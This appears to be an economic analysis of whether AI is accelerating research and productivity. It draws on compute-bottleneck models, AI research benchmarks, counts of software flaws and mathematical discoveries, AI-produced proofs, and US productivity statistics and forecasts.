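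*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies a task model like Benjamin Jones's to AI research. In this model, the tasks that only people can do limit how much research can be done, and the limit rises as AI takes over more of them. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61, unlimited AI labour could multiply research by about 370 once AI did 90% of the tasks.

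An explosion requires the ceiling to rise fast enough and the cost of running AI to fall fast enough for AI to supply the labour. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a ratio that must exceed 1, and estimates 3.45 for the ceiling but only 1.07 for running costs. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Running costs were the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations.

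The human tasks matter so little here because AI seems to be automating them very quickly. Since 2023, the length of task that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs, has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work in AI research. By comparison, Jones and Tonetti's estimate for private business as a whole is 1.7% a year.

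That calculation assumes that a task's length alone determines whether AI can do it, and it relies on 96 test tasks. Work that is hard to check, such as choosing a research direction, may resist automation for other reasons. Tadepalli also leaves out compute for experiments. The result is evidence that a shortage of human labour is not the main limit, but it doesn't show whether AI researchers would have enough compute for their experiments.

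*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to testing that by measuring whether better choices of experiment can save compute. An AI system proposed experiments on eight AI research problems and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them on a single Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The coding agent was the same throughout. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each problem was the standard for comparison.

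The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the experts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If σ were zero, skill could not replace compute and this saving would have been impossible, so the result is evidence against a σ of zero, at least for small experiments.

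But the final scores, which measure how good a solution each system eventually found, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. AI is getting much faster at reaching results that experts can also reach, but is improving more slowly at going beyond them. The problems also had quick feedback and clear scores, which much frontier research lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn add that the saving is in time on one chip, which doesn't mean a company could do the same research in the same time with fewer chips.

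Better judgement by AI might loosen the compute limit even if near-frontier experiments are essential. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI is no better than people at predicting full-scale results from small experiments. If AI could learn as much from experiments half as large, a company could run twice as many with the same chips. That would act like extra compute, so it would help even if σ were zero.

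But some improvements may need large models to work. Tadepalli cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who could account for a 6,930-fold gain in AI training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depended on scale, so most of that gain would not have appeared if companies had stopped building larger models. Cunningham and colleagues offer a more hopeful interpretation, that researchers looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more compute, and would look for different methods if they didn't.

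Even if compute strictly limited AI research, the research would still speed up, because the supply of chips is doubling about every seven months. Progress would then depend on how long companies could sustain that growth, which requires electricity, construction sites and investors or customers willing to pay. AI research could not get far ahead of the rest of the economy, which would have to supply its chips.

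## What AI has done to the pace of discovery so far

By late 2026, AI was doing a large part of the work in several research fields, including mathematics, software security and machine learning. If AI can reverse the fall in research productivity, these fields should be among the first where productivity rises.

Research output, discoveries and useful improvements can grow at very different speeds. Research output is the number of papers or the amount of code that researchers write. Discoveries add to what people know. Useful improvements let people make something better or more cheaply, and only these raise total factor productivity (TFP). Researchers can write ten times as many papers without discovering anything important, and a mathematician can settle a famous question without changing what any company can produce.

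### Discoveries up to August 2026

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, compiled public records of discovery for its August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?*. METR looked for a change of pace around January 2026, when AI's effects might have become visible. The note counts all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI, so it includes those by people who worked faster with AI's help. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

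The sharpest change was in software vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could use. The table scales the 2026 counts up to a full year to compare them with 2025.

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | 2026 rate compared with 2025 | Share of 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
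| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1% |

These counts don't show that research productivity rose, because research effort rose too. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in access to one of its models for finding and fixing flaws. METR suggests that heavy spending may explain part of the surge.

The new discoveries may also be less useful than the old ones. The number of reported flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by only 10%. That gap could close, since attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw. Some of the extra flaws were also more than trivial. In cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, the number rated above the lowest severity level rose from 2 to 14.

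In mathematics, METR found a probable acceleration but called the evidence weak. Output had clearly grown, with new papers in combinatorics rising from 377 in January to 743 in July. To count discoveries, METR used five lists of open problems, including the 23 that David Hilbert presented in 1900 and the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In 2026, AI helped solve three problems from these lists, counting one that it only half solved. One of the three was the Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude disproved in three or more dimensions. Three solutions are too few to establish a new rate.

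A much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős showed a clearer rise. But METR had to use the dates of the papers cited to guess when people solved each problem, which the list's maintainer advises against. The rise also began in 2024, and METR has no good explanation for that.

For algorithms, METR found seven records that go back far enough to show a trend. None had clearly accelerated.

| Record | What it measures | Progress up to August 2026 | Contribution credited to AI |
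|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model to a set standard | About 700-fold since 2019 | Five improvements, a small share of the total |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy | About 2 seconds, down from 2.59 | The latest accepted record |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a fixed sample of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 | None |
| Gurobi | Speed of optimization software on a fixed machine | 40% faster over four annual releases | None |
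| MIPLIB | Best known answers to a library of optimization problems | Most active in 2019 and 2020 | None |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess engine on a fixed machine | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | None |
| Matrix multiplication | Exponent in the number of steps required | 2.3713, down from 2.3737 in 2010 | None |

METR calls this "somewhat of a puzzle". In January, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that a simple, cheap AI method beat the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried. METR had expected such methods to speed up progress noticeably.

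Secrecy may be part of the answer, since AI companies have strong reasons to keep better training methods to themselves and have announced some gains without publishing the details. These gains also show how weak links limit overall progress. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system made one important calculation in training the Gemini model 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only 1%. The calculation must have taken up about 5% of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved only about 5%.

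### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

METR's cautious assessment of mathematics was soon out of date. On 6 October, OpenAI released results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson counts 372 results in his blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for many optimization problems, computers cannot efficiently find answers even slightly better than those from a standard method, assuming a large class of hard problems has no fast solution. Another result, L = BPL, shows that a computer with very little memory cannot solve more problems by making random choices.

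A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about how prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, produced it with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. The hypothesis is on three of METR's five lists.

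Earlier in the year, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician had asked Claude to attempt the same hypothesis. Claude did not solve it but found a related new result, which Anthropic described as an unintended by-product.

On 2 December, Anthropic released an answer to the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether a certain kind of transformation of an infinite-dimensional space must always map some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude constructed a transformation that does not. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), an independent review by Go Check Yourself, found that the formal proof passes three separate checkers.

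The clearest change in pace is in the matrix multiplication exponent, one of the series that METR had called flat. The number of steps needed to multiply two large square tables of numbers grows as their width raised to this exponent. Six improvements after 2010 lowered it by a total of 0.0024. OpenAI's October results included a method that lowered it by 0.12, to 2.25, which is about 50 times as much as the earlier six combined.

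Seven weeks later, OpenAI proved that no method can have a lower exponent, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. More research therefore cannot improve this record. People had worked on lowering the exponent for more than half a century, and AI reached the limit in weeks. This is an unusually pure case of researchers exhausting a supply of ideas.

### Why people had not found these proofs

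These results are evidence about why research productivity falls. Adding AI researchers produced hundreds of the remaining discoveries at once, so many of them must have been difficult mainly for people rather than inherently out of reach.

The burden of knowledge probably accounts for some of that difficulty. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a newsletter summary of the press coverage, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's observation that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. No human could easily master all of it, but an AI system can learn it in training. Alpöge said that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

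The invariant subspace problem suggests a different kind of difficulty, where a valuable idea is short but hard for people to find. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that the solution is only five pages long. Mathematicians could have written it down long ago if any of them had thought of the construction.

AI might therefore face a lower diminishing-returns parameter (β) in mathematics than people do. But a one-time jump in research effort would also produce a sudden burst of solutions. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). If the 372 results all came from those attempts, it succeeded on about 9% of them. The remaining problems are presumably harder on average, so running the same model on them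 again would bring fewer successes. To keep up the pace, developers would have to keep improving the model or find new problems it can solve.

Some of the proofs would also have arrived without AI. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists rushing to publish their own milestone result before the rumoured AI proof. Aaronson says that his colleagues had been nearing another of the October results, about the limits of simple quantum circuits. AI may have saved only a few years on problems like these, but perhaps much more on one that had been open since 1859.

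The research effort behind the proofs is harder to establish. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, while the Riemann hypothesis took months of repeated, expert guidance from Alpöge. Neither description includes the cost of developing the models. Between 2010 and 2024, the matrix multiplication exponent fell by an average of 0.00017 a year, so the fall in 2026 was about 700 times the earlier average. For research productivity to stay the same, effort on that one problem would have had to grow about 700-fold too, which seems very unlikely if the cost of developing the model is shared among all its uses. Research productivity in this part of mathematics has almost certainly begun to rise.

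### From theorems to economic growth

Even a large increase in mathematical discovery may add little to TFP. Many of the new theorems confirm what experts already believed. Aaronson writes that the truth of L = BPL was never in serious doubt, and mathematicians had long ago worked out what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true. Anyone who was already willing to rely on these statements can do nothing new now that they have been proved.

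Other results establish limits. A proof that no fast method exists for a problem can save researchers from looking for one, but it doesn't give a company a better product.

A theoretical breakthrough can make almost no practical difference, even when it produces a faster algorithm. The fast Fourier transform, which engineers use to process sound, images and radio signals, takes a number of steps proportional to n × log n for n data points. OpenAI's October results improved on this for the first time since the 1960s, replacing log n with log n to the power 0.9999999999999 (Aaronson isn't certain of the number of nines). For a trillion data points, this would save less than one step in a trillion, even if the new method had no overhead.

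In November, OpenAI improved on this greatly by showing that the exponent can be roughly one half, but no lower. That could save many more steps, but proofs like this describe what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. The earlier record methods for matrix multiplication save time only on matrices far too large for any real computer, so programmers don't use them.

People also don't yet understand most of the proofs. When Aaronson wrote about the October results, apparently nobody had understood more than a few of them. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, could not read its proof without AI's help. Formal checking establishes that a result is true, but engineers who want to adapt an idea usually need to know why it works. AI systems may be able to adapt the ideas themselves, and OpenAI's quick succession of results on matrix multiplication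 suggests that they don't have to wait for people to understand the proofs.

The first large economic effects could be negative. Aaronson expects some of the new algorithms to break encryption that is in use today. Companies would then have to replace it at considerable cost, just to be as secure as before.

### Skill at choosing experiments

Machine learning research depends on experiments, unlike mathematical research, which needs no laboratory. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts on the TasteVal benchmark.

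The study recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of the eight research problems. Efficiency is measured by how little computing time it takes to reach a given score. If the expert's best score took 40 hours of computing time and the AI system passed it after 20, the system is twice as efficient. Any further improvement in the system's score doesn't count toward efficiency, so efficiency can rise much faster than final scores, as it has recently.

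The efficiency of the leading systems now doubles every three months, compared with every 14 months before December 2025. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, while a human expert's cost about 32 times as much, at $9,123 including pay and computing.

The benchmark probably overstates AI's ability in one respect, because every problem comes with a clear and quick way to score a solution. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the problems and tested an earlier model, Opus 5.0. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the human level to 0.54. With only four problems, the fall could be due to chance, and the human experts had worked with the scoring method available.

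The AI systems were also worse than the experts at recognising when a result was due to luck. The best human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. One of the leading AI models rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

To look for original ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by how far each departed from published work. None of the submissions contained an entirely new component, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The better attempts mostly combined existing methods.

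However, the human submissions contained no wholly new components either, and 72% of them were combinations. The finding may therefore reflect what anyone can do in 40 hours of computing rather than a limit specific to AI. The October proofs also make it hard to argue that AI can only recombine existing ideas. Moshkovitz described the code invented for the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture as completely new and bizarre, and the new matrix multiplication method takes a different approach from the methods behind all the earlier records.

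### More papers on fewer topics

Across the sciences, AI has so far raised output more clearly than discovery. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many as those who didn't, but that the range of topics under study narrowed.

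Ambitious scientists with large teams and good computers may be quicker to adopt AI, and they would have published more anyway, so the threefold difference doesn't mean that AI tripled anyone's output. This doesn't explain the narrowing of topics as easily. Topics could narrow if AI helps most where data are already plentiful, and researchers crowd into the same well-studied questions. In the idea production function, such crowding appears as a lower λ.

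In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) found a similar pattern in ideas that AI systems themselves proposed. They gave five kinds of AI research agent small sets of related papers from 12 scientific fields, asked for new research ideas, and got 219,655 proposals. They used the text to measure how similar the proposals were to each other and to human work.

| Measure | AI-generated ideas | Human papers |
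|---|---|---|
| Variety within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's main topics covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI proposals were less varied than human papers and stayed closer to the work they started from, even though the models were told to be novel. Ideas from different models also overlapped, so using several models would not alone restore the lost variety.

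The last row of the table is the least convincing evidence of the three. The study counts an idea as forward-looking if other scientists soon worked on the same topic, so an original proposal that everyone ignored would score badly. The study also relied mostly on small models, and its strongest, GPT-5.4, is much less capable than the systems that produced the autumn's proofs. But GPT-5.4's ideas were the least varied of all, so greater ability did not bring greater variety in this test. AI's ideas were less varied than human papers in 11 of the 12 fields, with mathematics the exception.

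### More code than finished software

Software allows a more direct comparison between output and useful results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

At the top of that range, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release involved more than twice as much coding. Some of the extra coding may have improved existing programs without leading to a new release. Weak links could also explain the gap, because someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and test the result. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, a 2.8-fold increase in coding would raise releases by 30% if coding made up about 36% of the cost of a release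 and the other work stayed the same.

The downloads point to users' limited time and attention as another limit. Additional programs may compete for the same customers, so a developer's output can rise without much benefit to the economy. Fort and colleagues suggest the same happens when new products take sales from old ones.

### Drugs, materials and chips

All the large gains so far are in work that a computer can check. A proof checker can verify a theorem within hours or days, and a security researcher can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. METR points out that most science has no simple measure of success, so METR's records leave out most of physics, chemistry and biology. The only data on physical technologies in its note come from a database that stops in 2013, long before AI could have had much effect.

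Even a large acceleration in drug, materials and chip design would still be mostly invisible. With six years of trials, a drug that AI designed instantly at the start of 2026 would not reach patients until 2032. New materials need laboratory testing, and then a factory that can make them cheaply. AI could speed up chip design sooner because it is partly software work, but a better design raises productivity only after a manufacturer produces the chip and companies use it.

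The available evidence on medicine and materials science therefore concerns the earliest stage of research. Tang and Yang found that AI's proposals in both fields, as in the ten others, stayed closer to the starting papers than human research did. These proposals could still lead to better drugs or materials, since a small change to a known compound can be valuable, but scientists can find out only by making and testing the drugs and materials.

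### What each position would have predicted

If AI only offsets declining research productivity, it will contribute to research while the overall pace stays about the same. Progress in training small language models fit this pattern up to August. AI supplied some of the improvements, but the trend did not clearly change. The jump in mathematics doesn't fit a gradual offset, but it could be a level effect, or one-time gain. If so, the rate of new solutions should fall once AI has solved the problems within its reach.

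Those who think a shortage of ideas never limited growth would have expected the gap between code and downloads, because in their view developers who can produce far more software still have to find customers for it. They had less reason to expect the autumn's proofs, which showed that some ideas had been hard for people to find. But they could reply that a shortage of ideas like these, which have no immediate user, never held back the economy.

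A take-off driven by AI research should appear in AI research before it reaches the rest of the economy. The rapid rise in efficiency on TasteVal fits this prediction, and so does METR's separate finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The slower growth in final scores and the flat public records for algorithms fit it less well. But companies keep their best methods secret, so the public records could miss the early part of a take-off.

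The weak-link view predicts that AI will speed up some fields much more than others, and so far it has. In 2025, Benjamin Jones expected the largest gains in pure mathematics and software design, and he was right about mathematics. Software is harder for the theory to explain. Chess engines and optimization programs consist entirely of code and are easy to test, yet METR found no acceleration in either. Jones's model could explain this if AI couldn't yet do some essential part of the work, but nobody has identified that part.

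## What productivity statistics and forecasts show

American productivity is growing faster than it did before the pandemic, but most of the improvement appears to come from investment and fuller use of existing capacity. Economists who have looked for a contribution from AI have found only a small one.

### The latest figures

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a release from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A single quarter is weak evidence, though, partly because the bureau revises its estimates. It had first put third-quarter growth at 3.6%, and it had cut its first-quarter estimate from 0.8% to 0.3%, as Quartz (2026) reported.

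Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Growth by this measure has already returned to its 1947 to 2007 average.

But extra equipment also raises output per hour. Total factor productivity (TFP), which leaves out that effect, has improved less.

| Measure | Latest four quarters or year | Recent average | Earlier average |
|---|---|---|---|
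| Output per hour, BLS | 2.4% (to the third quarter of 2026) | 2.3% (since late 2019) | 1.5% (2007–2019) |
| TFP, BLS | 0.8% (2025) | 1.0% (2019–2025) | 0.6% (2007–2019) |
| TFP adjusted for utilisation, San Francisco Fed | −0.4% (to the second quarter of 2026) | 0.7% (since early 2023) | 0.5% (2005–2022) |

The annual TFP figures come from BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). The last row adjusts for how hard companies use their workers and machines. If a factory runs its machines for longer each day, measured TFP can rise without any improvement in technology.

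After this adjustment, TFP fell at an annual rate of more than 2% in each of the first two quarters of 2026, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*. Companies are unlikely to have lost know-how that quickly, so the fall mainly shows how unreliable short-term TFP figures are.

### Whether AI caused the pickup

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far. They attribute the recent pickup mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Most companies still use AI little or not at all, but the researchers think large and lasting productivity effects are likely. They had mostly completed their analysis by June, before the autumn's advances in mathematics.

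The timing partly supports this conclusion. *SF FedViews* (Li, 2026), a San Francisco Fed commentary, reports that output per hour grew 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026. Combined with the BLS figures, this implies growth of roughly 1.9% a year from late 2019 to the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared. The two series cover slightly different groups of businesses, but some of the pickup clearly came too early for generative AI to explain.

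Li also breaks down the growth in output per hour since 2023. Investment and fuller use of capacity contributed 1.3 of the 2.5 percentage points, nearly double their contribution between 2005 and 2022. TFP contributed 0.7 points, up from 0.5. Total growth rose by one point between the two periods, so TFP accounts for only about a fifth of the acceleration. During the computer boom of 1996 to 2004, TFP grew by 2% a year.

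If AI were behind the pickup, the industries that use it most should have improved most. Surveys show the highest adoption in professional services, information, finance and education. Li finds that the contribution of professional services to growth rose more than any other industry's between the pre-pandemic period and 2024–2025. The contributions of the other three did not rise.

The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) is more encouraging, reporting that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. This need not contradict Li, because an industry's contribution to national growth depends on its size as well as its productivity. AI should affect software and other information companies first, but their faster growth doesn't show that AI caused it.

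In Yicai's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), a Chinese business news report from July, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, calculates that output per hour has grown by 2.1% a year since late 2019. He estimates that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total over that time. Output per hour is about 4% higher than it would have been with growth of 1.5% a year, so AI would account for about an eighth of the extra gain.

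Furman expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to around 2.5% a year, and rejects the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Growth of 2.5% would be slower than the 3.3% a year from 1996 to 2004, so the increase would only partly restore that earlier rate.

Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more sceptical. Before the strong third quarter, he told Yicai that the productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, and that TFP had fallen in 2026. The BLS figures contradict his first claim, at least for 2024, when TFP rose by 1.5% and accounted for half the growth in output per hour. The San Francisco Fed's adjusted series supports his claim about 2026.

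The decline in workers' share of output could also be a sign of automation. Workers received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the BLS series began in 1947. Growth models predict that this share will fall when machines take over tasks, but higher profit margins would also lower it, and companies' profits per unit of output rose by 18.7% over the year.

### Data centres raise demand first

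AI companies buy chips and construct buildings long before their customers become more productive. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that spending on computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter. Furman says AI still affects the American economy mainly through this kind of demand, although its effect on supply may be growing.

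AI spending adds less to GDP than it appears to. If an American company buys $100 million of imported chips, investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so GDP doesn't change. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) points out that imports made up much of the AI spending, so its net contribution was more modest.

Construction and other domestic spending raise GDP, and they can also raise output per hour because busy companies use their existing staff and machines more fully. Neither effect requires AI to be useful. Total factor productivity (TFP) may even fall at first, since a new data centre counts as additional capital before companies have learned to make full use of it.

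Research poses a similar problem because the BLS treats a company's research as an investment, like a machine. In 2024, research contributed 0.7 percentage points of the 2.7% growth in capital input. An increase in research spending therefore appears first as more capital. TFP rises only if the research produces more than its estimated return, for example by helping other companies.

### Companies pay to reorganise before they gain

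Furman divides companies into three groups. Some have assigned many people to figure out how to use AI but haven't succeeded yet, so they use more hours to produce the same output. Most have barely started. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use AI well and become much more productive.

Economists use the term J-curve for a pattern in which productivity dips before it rises. Suppose AI makes a tenth of companies 15% more productive, while three-tenths become 5% less productive as they reorganise and the rest don't change. If the companies are all the same size, average productivity stays the same, so the statistics would show no effect even though a tenth of companies had already benefited from AI.

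Under the J-curve, weak productivity figures are compatible with a later boom, but they aren't evidence that one is coming. The figures would look the same at first if the technology never repaid the cost of reorganising.

A survey of executives supports part of Furman's account. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI adoption is widespread but shallow. Executives already report productivity gains, but the measured gains are smaller.

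The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy has entered a lasting period of fast productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the chance is 57% based on output per hour but only 21% based on TFP. The two measures also gave conflicting estimates when the model used only data up to 1997, although the computer boom had already begun by then. But this comparison uses only one historical boom, and a similar start doesn't guarantee a similar result.

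### Gains that arrive late or never appear

Discoveries often take years to reach customers, and even then their effect on productivity can take years to stand out from ordinary variation. Suppose annual TFP growth typically varies by about one percentage point around its trend. The margin of error for its average over several years is then roughly:

margin of error = 2 ÷ √(number of years)

Confirming a rise of half a percentage point in trend growth would take 16 years of data, while a one-point rise would take four years and a two-point rise one year. Economists could therefore detect a take-off quickly from annual figures, but would need much longer to detect a modest improvement.

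Long averages of productivity growth respond even more slowly. In *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum* (2026), the San Francisco Fed president compared AI with electrification and the internet on a chart of ten-year average productivity growth, and said AI's effect "doesn't look quite there". If growth had risen by one percentage point at the start of 2023 and stayed there, the ten-year average would have risen by only 0.4 points by the end of 2026.

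These figures omit some gains. BLS measures of private business exclude government and nonprofit organisations, so they leave out the output of public universities and many hospitals. GDP also doesn't count longer or healthier lives as output. Conversable Economist suggests health gains could matter more to people than AI's contribution to economic growth.

The US national accounts have no separate line for AI's contribution, so *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) estimates it indirectly.

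### Forecasts that count cheaper tasks

Two forecasts from 2024 use the same formula but differ by a factor of ten. Daron Acemoglu of MIT predicts that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel predict 0.68. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool, sets out their assumptions:

TFP gain = share of GDP from tasks AI could affect × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving × labour's share of income

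| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, extreme case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Share worth automating, or automated | 23% | 50% | 60% |
| Average saving | 27% | 40% | 80% (in logarithms) |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% over ten years | 6.8% over ten years | 13.4% over six years |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 2.10 points |

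Multiplying Acemoglu's four inputs gives 0.66%. Most of the gap between the two 2024 forecasts comes from the first two inputs, which cover how widely companies will use AI. Together, these make Aghion and Bunel's result about six and a half times as large as Acemoglu's. The forecasts differ less on how much AI saves the companies that use it.

Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% is a one-time rise in the level of productivity, so its effect on annual growth depends as much on how fast companies adopt AI as on the size of the gain. Baily and colleagues make the same point about generative AI. If companies achieved the 6.8% in five years instead of ten, it would add twice as much to growth each year, but for half as long.

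The formula has no term for faster discovery. Acemoglu left out AI's effects on scientific research because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within ten years. Aghion had earlier modelled automated research with Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, but his forecast with Bunel does not include that effect. Korinek and colleagues include research, but it contributes very little by 2030.

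This omission could matter a great deal. If AI doubled effective research effort overnight, with β at 3 and λ at 1, and companies could use new ideas immediately, TFP would be about 8% higher after ten years than without AI. That is more than the total gain estimated by Aghion and Bunel, and about 12 times Acemoglu's estimate. In practice, delays between discovery and use would push much of the gain beyond ten years.

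In a survey by Baslandze and colleagues, executives attributed productivity gains mainly to innovation and higher demand rather than to lower costs. This is another reason to think that cost savings are only part of the effect, though some of the gains may come at competitors' expense.

Growth may barely accelerate even when AI automates research. It barely rises for decades in Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation but explodes in the six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues, though both include automated research. The results differ mainly because of different assumptions about how soon AI will do most research tasks and how much the remaining tasks will limit its effect. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4% to 5% growth falls between the two.

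### What each position predicts for the early 2030s

The idea production function can turn the four positions into rough predictions. The table assumes 1% TFP growth in 2026, a β of 3 and a λ of 1, and it counts work done by AI as part of research effort. The figures are illustrations, not published forecasts.

| Position | Research effort in 2032, compared with 2026 | Change in research productivity, 2026–2032 | TFP growth in 2032 | What else would happen |
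|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI mainly offsets the decline | 1.2 times | −16% | 1.0% | AI makes up for slower growth in human research |
| Ideas were never the constraint | 4.2 times | −76% | 1.0% | Discoveries multiply, but few spread beyond the leading companies |
| Automated research causes a take-off | 4.2 times | −28% | 3.0% and rising | AI research speeds up first, then other fields |
| Growth accelerates slowly | 1.3 times | −17% | 1.1% | Progress is much faster in fields with few human tasks |

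In the take-off row, research effort must triple for growth to triple, and rise by a further 39% because discoveries along the way leave harder problems behind, for a total of about 4.2 times as much effort. The second row assumes the same surge in research but no increase in TFP growth. If AI also helped weaker companies adopt existing methods, TFP growth could be higher in that row without any contribution from new ideas.

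Research productivity falls in all four cases, so a continued decline wouldn't settle the dispute. The second and third rows show the clearest contrast, because research effort rises equally in both but TFP growth differs by two percentage points. A gap that large should be visible within a few years, unless discoveries are slow to be put to use.

By 2032, it would be almost impossible to tell whether AI was only offsetting declining research productivity or slowly accelerating growth, because the growth rates in the two scenarios differ by only 0.1 percentage points. If automation instead spread at the computer industry's pace, as in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, growth in the early 2030s could look much more like a take-off. Economists would then need to know whether growth was accelerating because AI was improving itself or because machines were taking over tasks throughout the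 economy.

Measuring research effort will also become harder, because the usual method divides research spending by the wages of skilled workers. At the costs in the TasteVal tests, this method would count 32 AI attempts at a research problem as one human attempt, even if each AI attempt was as good as the human one. It would therefore understate research effort, and research productivity could appear to recover when AI had only lowered the cost of research.

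An offset would be hard to see in productivity statistics. If human research effort stopped growing in 2026 and AI added nothing, TFP growth in the example would fall from 1% to about 0.85% by 2032. If AI fully offset the slowdown, growth would stay at 1%. That 0.15-point difference is far smaller than normal year-to-year variation. Evidence for an offset would have to come from research itself, showing AI doing a growing share of the work while human effort slowed and TFP growth held steady.
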